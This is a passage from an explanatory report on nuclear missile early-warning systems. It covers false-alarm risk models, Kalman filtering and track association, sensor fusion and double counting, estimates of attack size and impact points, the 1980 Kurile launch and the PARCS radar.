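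The results of models of this kind depend heavily on the time available to decide. Sennott returned to the subject in "Overlapping False Alarms: Reason for Concern?", a chapter of *Breakthrough* (1988), edited by Gromyko and Hellman. Barrett and colleagues used that chapter and work by Wallace and colleagues to estimate the average time to resolve a display conference at one to six minutes, most likely 3.5. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 conferences on possible threats. With 20 minutes to decide, as in an apparent ICBM attack, there is about a 7 percent chance that at least one conference would outlast the deadline. With a little over three minutes, as in an apparent submarine attack, about eight of the 21 would outlast it.

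Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed of these models in 2013. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure, and ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They estimated that the most likely rate of US-Russian crises was about one every 50 years, and assumed that in a crisis either country might act on a warning from a single type of sensor. Since no leader had ever faced a mistaken high-level warning in such a crisis, they let the probability of a launch in response range from zero to one.

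The mean estimate was a 2 percent chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false warning. The median was 0.9 percent, and the 90 percent interval ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, a 350-fold range. The mean fell to 1 percent under the assumption that mistaken launches could happen only during a crisis.

The absence of war makes the top of that range hard to believe. At a steady 7 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war for the 37 years the model covers would be about 7 percent. At 2 percent a year it would be about 47 percent, so the absence of war is only weak evidence against the mean estimate.

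Barrett and colleagues also treat a threat assessment conference as a sign that a second sensor system has corroborated the first, but the Mount Hebo conference of 1979 began with a report from one radar. Like Marsh, they assume that false indications occur independently. They advise giving less weight to specific results than to ranges and trends, and warn that failures outside the model could make the real risk higher.

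### What is no longer public

Marsh's annual counts end in 1983, but Barrett and colleagues still had to use them thirty years later, and tested what would happen if the true rate of false alarms had since fallen. Other evidence is secret or became public only after decades. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that false events had not stopped, but gave the detailed assessment of the warning system in a closed session. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published new information on threat assessment conferences more than forty years after they took place. Censors removed all ten measures of regional missile warning performance from the 2011 instruction that Hayes obtained.

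In 2016 Barrett wrote for RAND that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Such a method would need an estimate of the fraction of sensor errors that have a cause shared between sensors, and the published models do not provide one. To show with 95 percent confidence that this fraction is below 1 percent, investigators would have to trace the causes of about 300 false alarms and find that none were shared. Six threat assessment conferences are far too few for this. NORAD held 999 conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983, which might be enough if it published the cause of each one.

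## How separate detections become one track

Calculations of false-alarm rates treat each sensor's report as a yes or no, but real sensors produce streams of separate detections, some of them false. A satellite and a radar can confirm each other only if their detections come from the same missile, so computers have to combine detections into tracks. Each time new data arrive, the computers work out which detections belong to which object (data association) and use them to estimate the object's position and velocity (state estimation).

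### Estimating position and velocity

An object's state, for this purpose, is six numbers: three for position and three for velocity. Once a missile's engines have stopped and it has left the atmosphere, gravity is almost the only force on it, and its motion follows the equation:

acceleration = −μr / |r|³

Here r is the object's position relative to the centre of the Earth, and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². At an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, the equation gives an acceleration of 7.3 m/s² towards the Earth's centre. Six accurate numbers, three for position and three for velocity at one moment, therefore determine the rest of the path until re-entry, apart from small corrections such as the one for the Earth's flattened shape. While the engines are burning, the equation needs an extra term for thrust, which the defender does not know.

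The standard method for estimating a state from noisy data is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps an estimate x and a covariance matrix P, which holds the variance of each number in x and shows how their errors are related. The filter alternates between predicting the next state and correcting the prediction. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give formulas that, for an object nobody is steering, reduce to:

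Predict: x′ = Ax and P′ = APAᵀ + Q

Update: x = x′ + K(z − Cx′) and P = (I − KC)P′, where K = P′Cᵀ(CP′Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

The matrix A moves the state forward in time, and Q allows for motion that A leaves out. The new measurement is z, C converts a state into the measurement it should produce, and R is the variance of the sensor's errors. The gain K sets how far the filter moves from its prediction towards the measurement.

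Suppose a radar tracks a missile along a straight line. The filter estimates its position as 1,000 km with a variance of 4 km², and its speed as 6 km/s with a variance of 0.05. Ten seconds later the predicted position is 1,060 km. Its variance has grown to 4 + 10² × 0.05 = 9, because any error in speed has added to the error in position for ten seconds. The radar then measures 1,066 km with an error variance of 16. The gain for position is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, so the new estimate is 1,060 + 0.36 × 6 = 1,062.2 km, and the variance falls to 5.76. Real radars measure distance much more precisely, but the arithmetic is the same.

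The filter also corrects its estimate of the missile's speed, which the radar did not measure, because a missile that is further along than predicted is probably faster than estimated. The covariance between the predicted errors in position and speed is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the gain for speed is 0.5 / 25 = 0.02, and the 6-kilometre discrepancy raises the speed estimate from 6 to 6.12 km/s.

These formulas require linear equations. The equations for missile tracking are nonlinear because gravity changes along the missile's path and radars measure distances and angles, so tracking needs a variant of the filter. An extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate. An unscented Kalman filter puts a few sample points through the exact equations, which Gammelli and colleagues say generally works better on strongly nonlinear problems. Either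 variant can combine data from different sensors, such as an infrared satellite that measures only direction and a radar that also measures distance, using a separate C and R for each.

The choice of Q matters most for weapons that manoeuvre. A coasting warhead follows the gravity equation so closely that Q can be tiny. A glide vehicle turning at 20 m/s² would be a kilometre from its predicted position after ten seconds, and a filter with a tiny Q would give too little weight to the measurements showing this. A larger Q lets the filter follow turns but makes the track less precise.

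The basic filter's reported variance does not depend on whether the sensors agree, since z appears in neither formula for P. Suppose two sensors, each with an error variance of 4, place an object at 100 and 102 km. With no other data, the combined estimate is 101 km with a variance of 2. If they place it at 90 and 112 km, the result is the same, although probably either one sensor is faulty or the two have detected different objects. If a system passes on only the estimate and its variance, the recipient cannot see this disagreement.

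### Deciding which detections belong together

A tracker first applies a gate, a test of whether a detection is close enough to the predicted position to belong to the track. It squares the distance between the detection and the prediction, then divides by the variance expected for that distance. In the radar example, this gives 6² / 25 = 1.44. If the filter's assumptions are right, 99 percent of genuine detections score below 6.63, a threshold from the chi-squared distribution for one measured quantity. Here, that threshold accepts detections within 12.9 km of the prediction. If the radar misses a scan, the prediction becomes less certain and the gate widens to 16.3 km after 20 seconds. The same test shows that the sensors reporting 90 and 112 km disagree, because the difference between their reports scores 22² / 8 = 60.5, well above the threshold.

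Matching a satellite's track to a radar's is harder because about four minutes pass between burnout and the radar's first detection in the earlier example of a 10,000-kilometre flight. In that time, a 50 m/s error in the estimated burnout speed grows to a position error of roughly 12 km. Silos in a missile field may be only a few kilometres apart, so several radar tracks could fit one plume. If ten plumes match ten radar tracks as a group, mixing up individual pairs barely weakens the confirmation of an attack, but it matters more when officers try to determine where each missile is going.

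When several detections fall inside several gates, the tracker needs a rule for deciding which detection belongs to which track. Suppose a radar is watching two missiles whose paths cross. Across their direction of flight, missile A moves 1 km north per scan and missile B moves 1 km south. The tracker predicts that A will be at 0 km and B at 1 km on the next scan. The differences between genuine detections and predictions have a standard deviation of 1 km. The radar detects objects at 0.6 and 2.0 km. Either the missiles have not yet crossed and A is the object at 0.6 km, or they have crossed and A is the object at 2.0 km.

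| Method | Position used to update A | Position used to update B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, each track separately | 0.6 km | 0.6 km |
| Nearest neighbour, closest pair first | 2.0 km | 0.6 km |
| Global nearest neighbour | 0.6 km | 2.0 km |
| Joint probabilistic data association | 0.88 km | 1.72 km |
| Multiple hypothesis tracking | Keeps both options | Keeps both options |

If each track takes its nearest detection, both take the one at 0.6 km and the other goes unused. Matching the closest pair first prevents both tracks from taking the same detection, but leaves A with one 2 km from its prediction. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of the field, notes that this procedure does not guarantee the best overall match. Global nearest neighbour compares complete pairings and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances. Here it picks the pairing in which the missiles have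 not crossed, because that sum is 0.6² + 1.0² = 1.36, compared with 2.0² + 0.4² = 4.16 if they have.

Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) turns these sums into probabilities. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the relative probability of a pairing is e raised to minus half its sum, which gives about an 80 percent chance that the missiles have not yet crossed. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the tracker as then updating each track with a probability-weighted sum of the possible measurements. For A, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.88 km. The full method also allows for missed and false detections.

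Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) postpones the choice and keeps a separate set of tracks for each pairing. Suppose each update moves a track halfway to its detection. For the following scan, the tracker predicts A at 1.3 km and B at 0.5 km if the missiles had not yet crossed, or A at 2.0 km and B at −0.2 km if they had. When the radar then detects objects at 3.0 and −1.0 km, the probability that they had already crossed rises from 20 to 58 percent, which reverses the choice that global nearest neighbour made.

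Keeping every hypothesis takes a lot of computation. With two missiles, the number of hypotheses doubles at every scan, reaching about 1,000 after ten scans. With ten missiles close together, a single scan allows 3.6 million pairings of detections with tracks. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedies, which are to discard unlikely hypotheses and to make a final choice of pairings for each scan after a fixed number of further scans.

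They also show that when objects stay close together, JPDA tracks tend to merge and MHT tracks tend to move apart. If two objects are at −1 and 1 and each detection is equally likely to belong to either, JPDA places both objects at 0. MHT tracks move apart because MHT chooses the likeliest pairing, which assigns the northernmost detection to the northernmost track even when that is wrong. Their formula for a simple case shows that two objects one standard deviation of measurement noise apart appear 1.4 standard deviations apart on average. For the same reason, when two objects cross, their MHT tracks "bounce" more often than they cross.

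Two coasting missiles are easier to separate than two crossing aircraft because a missile cannot turn sharply with its engine off. After a few scans, a hypothesis in which both missiles turned sharply fits the data badly. A warhead, a decoy and the spent last stage of one missile are harder to separate because they travel on nearly parallel paths at almost the same speed. If the tracks of the warhead and decoy swap, the decoy takes on the warhead's label, and wrongly labelled tracks have led air defence crews to kill people.

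Belief propagation, a newer method, approximates the association probabilities by passing partial results between objects and detections. Kropfreiter and colleagues simulated two objects that approached each other, moved in parallel and then separated. Over 1,000 runs, the JPDA tracks tended to merge and were slow to separate, while belief propagation kept the tracks close to their true spacing. However, belief propagation understates how uncertain the tracks are.

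### Where the fusion happens

Engineers can run these calculations at one centre or spread them over several sites. The choice affects provenance, the record of which sensor and processing step produced each part of an assessment.

In a centralized design, every sensor sends its detections to one centre. Gammelli and colleagues call this statistically efficient, but it needs a lot of communications capacity and creates a single point of failure. A centralized design can also preserve the most provenance. Analysts can remove a suspect sensor's data and recompute the track, but only if the centre has stored every detection with its source.

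In a decentralized design, each site builds its own tracks and sends them to the centre. This suits dual phenomenology, since the centre can check whether an infrared track and a radar track agree before combining them. But the centre does not receive the individual detections, so it cannot correct a site that assigned one to the wrong missile.

A hierarchical design combines detections in stages, for example at the sensor site, then at a regional centre, then at the national command post. Each stage summarises the one below, so the people at the top may receive a single track with no indication of its sources. Designers can prevent this by also sending up the lower-level reports.

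*Command and Control (C2) and Data Handling*, a description from the office of the National Security Space Architect using information from 1997, says that in the 1990s US radars and infrared systems sent messages to warning centres at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Computers at the centres correlated the messages and passed launch and impact data to other command posts, which also received the sensor sites' own messages. In 1980, the radar data that would confirm an ICBM attack had reached those command posts only through NORAD. The newer arrangement let officers compare the combined picture with the sites' messages, though these were themselves summaries of raw detections.

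Regional warning used a spoken version of the same idea. Under USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), after the first unit announced a launch, the warning centre polled the other reporting units. Each could concur, give only the details on which it differed, or say it had nothing to report. The centre then summarised the reports, leaving out information it judged invalid. Everyone on the line could hear which unit had reported what. However, the units answered after hearing the first report, and some could be processing data from the same satellites, so a unit that said "concur" was not necessarily confirming the launch independently.

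### From objects to threats

In the 1980s a US military research group, the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), divided data fusion into levels. A later revision added level 0.

| JDL level | What it estimates | Example in missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signal | Whether the data contain a detection | A hot spot stands out against sunlit cloud |
| 1: object | Each object's position, velocity and identity | One missile's track |
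| 2: situation | How the objects are related | Forty tracks began in one missile field |
| 3: threat | What the situation could lead to | The tracks lead towards American silos |
| 4: process refinement | How to get better data | Operators point a radar along the predicted path |

Kalman filters and association methods work at level 1, where results can be checked objectively against the gravity equation. Levels 2 and 3 have no comparable equation, so estimates there depend more on judgement and on assumptions about the enemy.

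Errors pass upwards through the levels. If software turns one missile into two tracks at level 1, the level 2 picture includes an extra missile and the level 3 assessment shows a larger attack. Expectations can also affect the lower levels, since officers who expect an attack may lower the detection threshold and so create extra tracks.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining tracks makes an estimate more precise only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose two tracks of one missile each have an error variance of 4 km², and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The variance of their average is:

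(4 + 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 4) / 4 = 3.6

A filter that assumes the tracks' errors are independent calculates a variance of 2. Its 95 percent interval would contain the missile only about 86 percent of the time. Averaging more tracks of the same kind widens the discrepancy. With ten, the true variance would be 3.28, but the filter would calculate 0.4.

The same assumption makes two tracks match too easily. If their errors are independent, the difference between two positions has a variance of 8 km², and tracks 5 km apart score 25 / 8 = 3.1, within the 6.63 gate. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is 1.6 km² and the score is 15.6, which suggests two separate missiles. Software that treats the errors as independent could therefore merge two missiles into one track and overstate the precision of that track's position.

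Tracks from different sites can have correlated errors because of shared starting estimates, overlapping observations, common models of motion and relayed information, according to *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026). A cue from a satellite to a radar could introduce a shared starting estimate. Suppose the satellite's track predicts a missile's position with a variance of 9, and the radar site starts from that prediction and adds its own measurement, which has a variance of 16. The radar site's track then has a variance of 5.76, as in the earlier example. If the warning centre combines this track with the satellite's as though they were independent, the variance falls to 3.5, although nobody has collected any new data.

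The radar site can avoid this by sending only the information its own measurement added. Information here means the inverse of the variance, and independent contributions add, so variances of 9 and 16 combine to give 5.76 (1/9 + 1/16 = 1/5.76). Gammelli and colleagues show that this gives the same result as sending all the raw measurements to one centre, provided every site starts from the same estimate and the equations are linear.

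When nobody knows how the errors are related, covariance intersection offers a cautious alternative. It combines estimates x₁ and x₂, with covariances P₁ and P₂, as follows:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes P smallest by some measure, such as the sum of its variances. Because the two weights add up to one, information that both tracks contain counts only once.

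For the two tracks with a variance of 4, the method gives 4 whatever the weight. This is slightly pessimistic, since the true variance of their average is 3.6, but it is much closer than 2. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses a similar example to show that the method reports no lower variance when it combines two equally good estimates of a single quantity. It can report a lower variance when the tracks are precise in different directions. If one radar has a variance of 1 north-south and 9 east-west, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection gives 1.8 in both directions, while assuming independence would give 0.9.

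In a simulation in *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026), fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident as the correlation rose, while covariance intersection stayed cautious. Researchers have developed less cautious variants. One divides each track into an independent part and a dependent part, although *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) questions whether real tracks divide so neatly. All these methods deal with errors in the position of a real object, so if someone feeds a test recording into both sensors' data, covariance intersection will produce a plausible track of a missile that does not exist.

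An exact copy of a message is the extreme case, since its errors have a correlation of 1 with the original's. The US warning system creates such copies by sending each report along two paths. The communications processor removes the slower copy before any further processing, which Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, quoted by Hayes, calls duplicate message elimination. The processor also keeps a journal of messages and controls for their age.

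A measurement's age matters because missiles move fast. An object travelling at 7 km/s covers 35 km in five seconds. If a copy arrived five seconds late and the software treated it as a new detection, it would fall outside the 12.9-kilometre gate in the radar example and could start a second track. Gammelli and colleagues recommend using the time of measurement instead of the time of arrival, and keeping a short history of estimates so that the software can insert late data at the right point.

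Duplicate message elimination removes only copies of the same message. A satellite report and a radar track that began from it have different contents, so the software would keep both even though they rest on the same evidence. It also might not catch the duplication when an operator releases reports of one missile under two track numbers. In that case the crew has to cancel one message and report the correct version by voice.

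### Combining evidence about identity

A tracker may also have to decide what an object is, such as a warhead or a decoy. Suppose one radar's data on how the object tumbles are 19 times as likely for a warhead as for a decoy, and another radar's data on its size are nine times as likely for a decoy as for a warhead. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by both ratios. If warheads and decoys were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 19 to 9 in favour of a warhead, a probability of 68 percent. If the attacker released nine decoys for every warhead, the probability of a warhead is 19 percent.

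Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allows a source to leave part of its support uncommitted. Suppose the tumbling data give 0.9 to "warhead" and 0.1 to "either", while the size data give 0.8 to "decoy" and 0.2 to "either". Dempster's rule combines them:

m(C) = Σ m₁(A)m₂(B) / (1 − k)

Here m is the support for a possibility. The sum covers every pair A and B whose overlap is C, and k is the total for pairs in which A and B contradict each other. Here k is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rule discards that 72 percent and rescales the rest, leaving 64 percent for "warhead", 29 percent for "decoy" and 7 percent for "either". The probability of a warhead is therefore between 64 and 71 percent.

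With equal priors, the two methods nearly agree. They differ when the prior is lopsided or unknown, because Dempster–Shafer theory can give an answer without one. That is attractive if nobody knows how many decoys the attacker uses. But if decoys outnumbered warheads nine to one, an officer who acted on "64 to 71 percent" would be badly misled, because that range does not take the ratio into account.

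The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known objection to Dempster's rule, based on sources that strongly conflict. Suppose one source gives 99 percent to "warhead" and 1 percent to "debris", while another gives 99 percent to "decoy" and 1 percent to "debris". Dempster's rule then gives 100 percent to "debris", although each source gave it only 1 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result if these figures are used as likelihoods and the priors are equal. The mistake is in the inputs, because each source gives zero to the other's preferred answer and neither allows for a faulty sensor.

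The usual repairs give very different results. To allow for faults, a Bayesian analyst can assume that each source has a 1 percent chance of being useless, which gives 49 percent for a warhead, 49 percent for a decoy and 3 percent for debris, after rounding. Ronald Yager's variant of Dempster's rule instead assigns all the contradictory support, 99.99 percent of the total, to "unknown". Under either method, two sensors that had detected nothing useful could produce much the same figures, so officers would need to see k or the separate reports to recognise a contradiction.

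Double counting also affects estimates of an object's identity. Entering the tumbling data twice, as if the two entries were independent, would raise the Bayesian probability of a warhead from 95 to 99.7 percent before any other evidence is considered, and the Dempster–Shafer support from 90 to 99 percent.

### Methods documented in the US system

Official documents show that American warning centres correlate sensor reports, number their tracks and delete duplicate messages. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes describes, the upgraded early-warning radars also send missile tracks and "state vectors" to the missile defence system, so those radars must estimate position and velocity. The main infrared ground station fuses satellite data into event reports. USSTRATCOM's 2004 directive lists an abbreviation for "Correlation Index", which may be a score for how well two reports match.

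Hayes's account names no particular filter or association method. Kalman filtering is a safe guess, since *Radar networks* says it and its derivatives are commonly used to estimate targets' positions. Some form of gating is almost as likely. JPDA or MHT is less likely, because global nearest neighbour might be good enough when missiles are well separated. Covariance intersection and Dempster–Shafer theory are the most speculative. Both would address real problems in missile warning, but the evidence here for covariance intersection comes mainly from work on robots, drones and general tracking.

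An undated notice on the tender website BidNet Direct contains a request for information on "advanced correlation and fusion" for a NORAD command system. The system would combine tracks from ITW/AA with intelligence, regional sources and C2BMC, the missile defence command network. This could make double counting harder to avoid, because the upgraded radars supply both ITW/AA and missile defence. One radar's track could reach NORAD by two routes and in two formats, and software that looks for duplicate messages might not recognise the two versions as the same evidence.

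## Estimating how many missiles are coming and where they are going

Warning officers use tracks to estimate the size of an attack, but "size" can mean the number of missiles launched, the number of warheads they carry, the number of objects in flight or the expected damage. These figures can differ widely. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, it fired about 120 ballistic missiles, according to the American Physical Society. About half failed at launch or in flight, leaving roughly 60 heading towards Israel, and about ten warheads hit their targets.

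A nuclear attack could produce larger differences, because one missile can carry several warheads and decoys. Suppose an attacker launches 20 missiles, each with three warheads and five decoys, and one fails in the boost phase. The other 19 release 57 warheads and 95 decoys and leave 19 spent stages, for a total of 171 objects, not counting debris.

| Meaning of "size" | In this example | What it rests on | When officers learn it |
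|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles launched | 20 | Infrared satellites | In the first three to five minutes |
| Objects in flight | 171 or more | Radars | From about minute 8 |
| Warheads carried | 57 | Inference from the missile type and the radar data | Late, and perhaps never exactly |
| Expected damage | Depends on yields and targets | Calculation from predicted impact points | After radar tracking, with detonation detectors correcting it later |

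The number of missiles is the earliest figure available, but it is a poor guide to the damage. Officers also need to know what each figure measures, since reports of "20" and "171" could describe the same attack.

### Counting too few

The Defense Support Program's infrared satellites rotated six times a minute, so each scanned a given place once every ten seconds. *Launch Detection Satellite System Engineering Error Analysis* (Beaulieu, Alfriend and Jerardi, 1998) describes an array of just over 6,000 detector cells covering the Earth's radius, so each cell must have covered about a kilometre of ground or more on average. Two missiles fired seconds apart from one submarine climb almost straight up from the same spot, so a satellite might at first detect a single bright source. The count should correct itself once the missiles turn towards their targets and their plumes separate. Until then,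 the software could also misidentify the type of missile, because it identifies types by brightness and the two plumes are merged.

Radars can also show several objects as one. A beam one degree wide is 35 km across at a distance of 2,000 km, and a radar separates objects inside the beam mainly by their distance from it. A pulse with a bandwidth of 1 MHz can separate objects whose distances differ by about 150 metres. Two warheads flying side by side at the same distance may appear as one echo.

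Gaps in coverage reduce the count further. If 100 launchers were spread evenly over an area graded green for one type of sensor, as many as 25 could lie outside that sensor type's coverage.

Even good coverage does not guarantee an exact count. If a sensor independently detects each of 100 missiles with 99 percent probability, it will almost certainly detect the attack but has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one missile.

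### Counting too many

Space has no air to slow light objects, so everything a missile releases follows much the same path as the warhead. The American Physical Society lists spent upper stages, pieces of insulation, debris from unburned fuel, decoys and fragments that the attacker creates on purpose, and calls the whole group a "threat cloud". In the example above, a radar that counted every object in the cloud as a warhead would overstate the attack threefold.

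Duplicate tracks, including those created when an operator releases the same track twice, make the total too high. If a warhead leaves one radar's view and later enters another's, the warning centre will count it twice unless software matches the two tracks.

Some overcounting is deliberate. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes describes, the Missile Warning Center gives regional commanders a "worst case" account of a missile event and identifies any information it knows to be false. A worst-case account suits regional warning, but it would inflate an estimate used to choose a nuclear response.

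Comparing the two sensors' counts can expose some of these errors. Twenty plumes should lead to about 20 clusters of objects, or slightly fewer if some missiles fail. If a radar reported 50 clusters, either the radar was wrong or the satellites had missed 30 launches. Matching totals can still contain errors, because one merged plume and one duplicate track cancel out.

### From burnout speed to impact point

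While a missile's engines are burning, its target is almost impossible to predict. *A Ballistic Missile Primer* (Fetter, 1990) tabulates the burnout speed (the speed when the engines stop) needed for each range: 5.43 km/s for 4,000 km, 6.25 km/s for 6,000 km, and 7.68 km/s for 14,000 km. A long-range ICBM can pass through all these speeds within about a minute, and it can also steer.

Fetter's range equation becomes simpler for a missile that burns out at ground level and takes the most fuel-efficient path:

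range = 2R arcsin(v²R / (2μ − v²R))

Here v is the burnout speed, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and μ is the gravitational constant from the tracking equation. A speed of 7.20 km/s gives a range of about 10,000 km, and each additional metre per second adds about 6 km. In Fetter's table, increasing the range from 8,000 to 12,000 km takes an extra 670 m/s, which is nearly the same rate.

An error of 50 m/s in the estimated burnout speed therefore moves the predicted impact point by about 300 km. A warning centre would need to know the speed to within about 8 m/s, or roughly 0.1 percent, to distinguish a missile field from a city 50 km further along the path.

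At this range, a one-degree error in heading moves the impact point 111 km sideways, while the same error in the angle of climb changes the range by only about 8 km. The angle of climb has less effect because it is already the one that gives the greatest range for that speed, and range changes little near that angle.

Large departures from an ordinary path can cause large errors in the predicted impact point. The American Physical Society's technical supplement, APS (2025), describes a 2017 test in which North Korea fired its Hwasong-15 ICBM almost straight up. The missile reportedly rose to about 4,500 km, flew for 53 minutes and landed only 950 km away. Reaching that height takes a burnout speed of about 7.2 km/s, the same as for a 10,000 km flight on an ordinary path. A warning centre that knew the missile's type and speed but not its angle could have predicted an impact on the wrong continent.

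### How the threat fan narrows

Infrared satellites have to estimate burnout indirectly. In the method Beaulieu and colleagues model, software first uses a plume's brightness to choose a missile type from a database. That type's stored profile gives its expected height and distance travelled at each moment. The software next adjusts six numbers, including the launch time, position and heading, until the profile fits the directions in which the satellites saw the plume. Each sighting supplies two angles, so fitting six numbers takes at least three sightings. The software then extends the path from burnout to impact.

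Scans ten seconds apart do not show exactly when a missile's engines stopped. The software places burnout midway between the last sighting and the next scan, unless the missile's maximum burn time comes sooner, so the estimated time could be wrong by up to five seconds. For an ICBM accelerating at 80 m/s², about eight times the acceleration of gravity, this produces a speed error of up to 400 m/s. If the estimated speed is 7.2 km/s, an error that large means the range could be anything from about 8,000 to 13,000 km.

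Beaulieu and colleagues simulated three satellites observing a missile with a 300-kilometre range. The error ellipse, the area of likely error around an estimated point, averaged 0.1 km² at launch and 14 km² at impact. Scanning every 2.5 seconds reduced the impact area to about 3 km². The simulation assumed that the software identified the missile correctly and that the missile followed its profile exactly. The results also do not apply to ICBMs, because a velocity error of 1 m/s moves the impact point about 17 times as far on a 10,000-kilometre flight as on a 300-kilometre one.

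Radar considerably narrows the range of possible impact points. Suppose a radar picks up the missile at minute 8 and measures its position along the path once a second, with a standard error of 100 metres. By then, an error of 1 m/s in the estimated speed moves the predicted impact point by 4.3 km instead of 6 km, because the missile has less distance left to fly. The radar figures below are two standard errors either way.

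| Data available | Uncertainty in speed | Uncertainty in range |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared only | ±400 m/s | 8,000 to 13,000 km |
| 10 seconds of radar | ±22 m/s | ±95 km |
| 30 seconds of radar | ±4 m/s | ±18 km |
| 60 seconds of radar | ±1.5 m/s | ±6 km |

The fan narrows more slowly from side to side because radars measure distance better than direction. If the radar's error in direction is 0.1 degrees, each measurement is uncertain by about 6 km sideways at this distance. After 30 seconds, the radar alone could predict the sideways position of the impact only to within about 270 km.

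Combining the radar track with the satellites' launch point greatly reduces the sideways uncertainty in the predicted impact point, to about 5 km. A line from the launch point through the missile's present position gives its heading, provided the missile did not swerve during the boost phase. But the prediction then depends on both sensors, so an error in the satellites' launch point would also affect what looks like a radar prediction.

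### The Kurile launch of March 1980

In March 1980, a Soviet training launch led to a threat assessment conference while the fan was still wide. Odom (1980) described the event to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. Launches from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, were "not unusual", but one missile's fan reached as far as Oregon.

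The missiles came down in Kamchatka, northeast of the Kuriles. The shortest path from the islands to Alaska also starts towards the northeast, so heading alone would not clearly separate a test from an attack, but burnout speed would. By Fetter's figures, a missile needs about 3 km/s to fly 1,000 km, roughly the distance to Kamchatka, and more than 6 km/s to reach Oregon, some 6,000 km away.

The missile's type should have ruled out Oregon as well. Hart and Goldwater identify the missiles as SS-N-6s, submarine-launched weapons with a range of no more than about 3,000 km. The software may not yet have identified the type, or may have drawn the fan without using that information. A computer fault is also possible, since Odom mentions that duty officers had to sort out "anomalies" in the displays.

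The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m. Washington time, two minutes before the conference began. The president's airborne command post started to roll as the conference began, and the conference ended five minutes later. Missiles take about eight minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres, so by then they had probably landed or were about to. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it.

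The case also shows how hard it is to settle even a small count. Odom's memo refers to two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater's report seven months later gives four. Perhaps only two were in flight when the conference began, or perhaps the sensors tracked only two of the four.

### What PARCS adds

The Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System (PARCS), in North Dakota near the Canadian border, is the American warning radar most closely associated with counting the missiles in an attack. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Space Surveillance Sensors* (2012), the United States built it for Safeguard, a missile defence system that shut down in early 1976 after a few months of operation. Missile defence requires knowing how many objects are arriving and where each will land, and a warning centre needs the same information to characterize an attack. U.S. Space Force's *Perimeter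 Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System* lists the radar's main task as watching for missiles launched towards North America and collecting data on their launch and predicted impact.

A government entry from 1998, *Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System (PARCS)*, describes a north-facing radar that covers a 140-degree arc. An attack from the south would not cross its field of view. The radar operates between 420 and 450 MHz. A pulse that used this whole band could distinguish objects whose distances from the radar differ by about five metres, though the radar does not necessarily use the whole band.

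The blog Science and Technology News (2012) says PARCS is the only missile-warning sensor that can characterize an attack and determine the number and types of missiles entering its coverage. "Only" is probably too strong, because the 2011 instruction also assigns attack "warning and assessment" to the upgraded early-warning radars. The blog adds that PARCS can give the earliest and next times of impact.

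PARCS's main drawback is that its data come late. Hart and Goldwater expected it to detect ICBMs in the "terminal phase", apparently meaning the last part of the flight and not just the final minute. For the 10,000-kilometre flight used throughout, a warhead aimed near the radar would rise above its horizon about 11 minutes before impact, or at minute 21. PARCS would therefore have at most four minutes to improve the estimate before the minute-25 deadline for launching Minuteman missiles, and the commanders' conference would need some of that time.

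### From impact points to attack types

A warning centre can compare the predicted impact points with a list of known sites to work out what kind of attack is under way. Impacts spread across a missile field suggest an attack on silos, while impacts at a few airfields suggest one on bombers. The attacker's purpose in choosing those targets is a separate question.

| Apparent targets | Likely pattern of impacts | Why it matters for the response |
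|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Many points spread across the missile fields | Missiles still in the silos may be lost |
| Bomber bases | A few airfields, perhaps hit early by submarine missiles | Bombers can take off and still be recalled |
| Command centres | A handful of points, perhaps the first to be hit | Leaders may lose the means to give later orders |
| Cities | Population and industrial centres | Holding back may no longer protect the cities |

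*Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains why these distinctions became more important. Under the older American doctrine, the warning system mainly had to detect and confirm an attack so that the president could order massive retaliation. By 1981, analysts expected that the Soviet Union might attack military sites first. The president might then avoid hitting Soviet cities in the first response, for fear of a second strike on American cities. To make that choice, the president would need a warning system that could show what the attack was aimed at. An attack could involve thousands of warheads aimed at silos and other military installations, or only dozens aimed at a special group of facilities.

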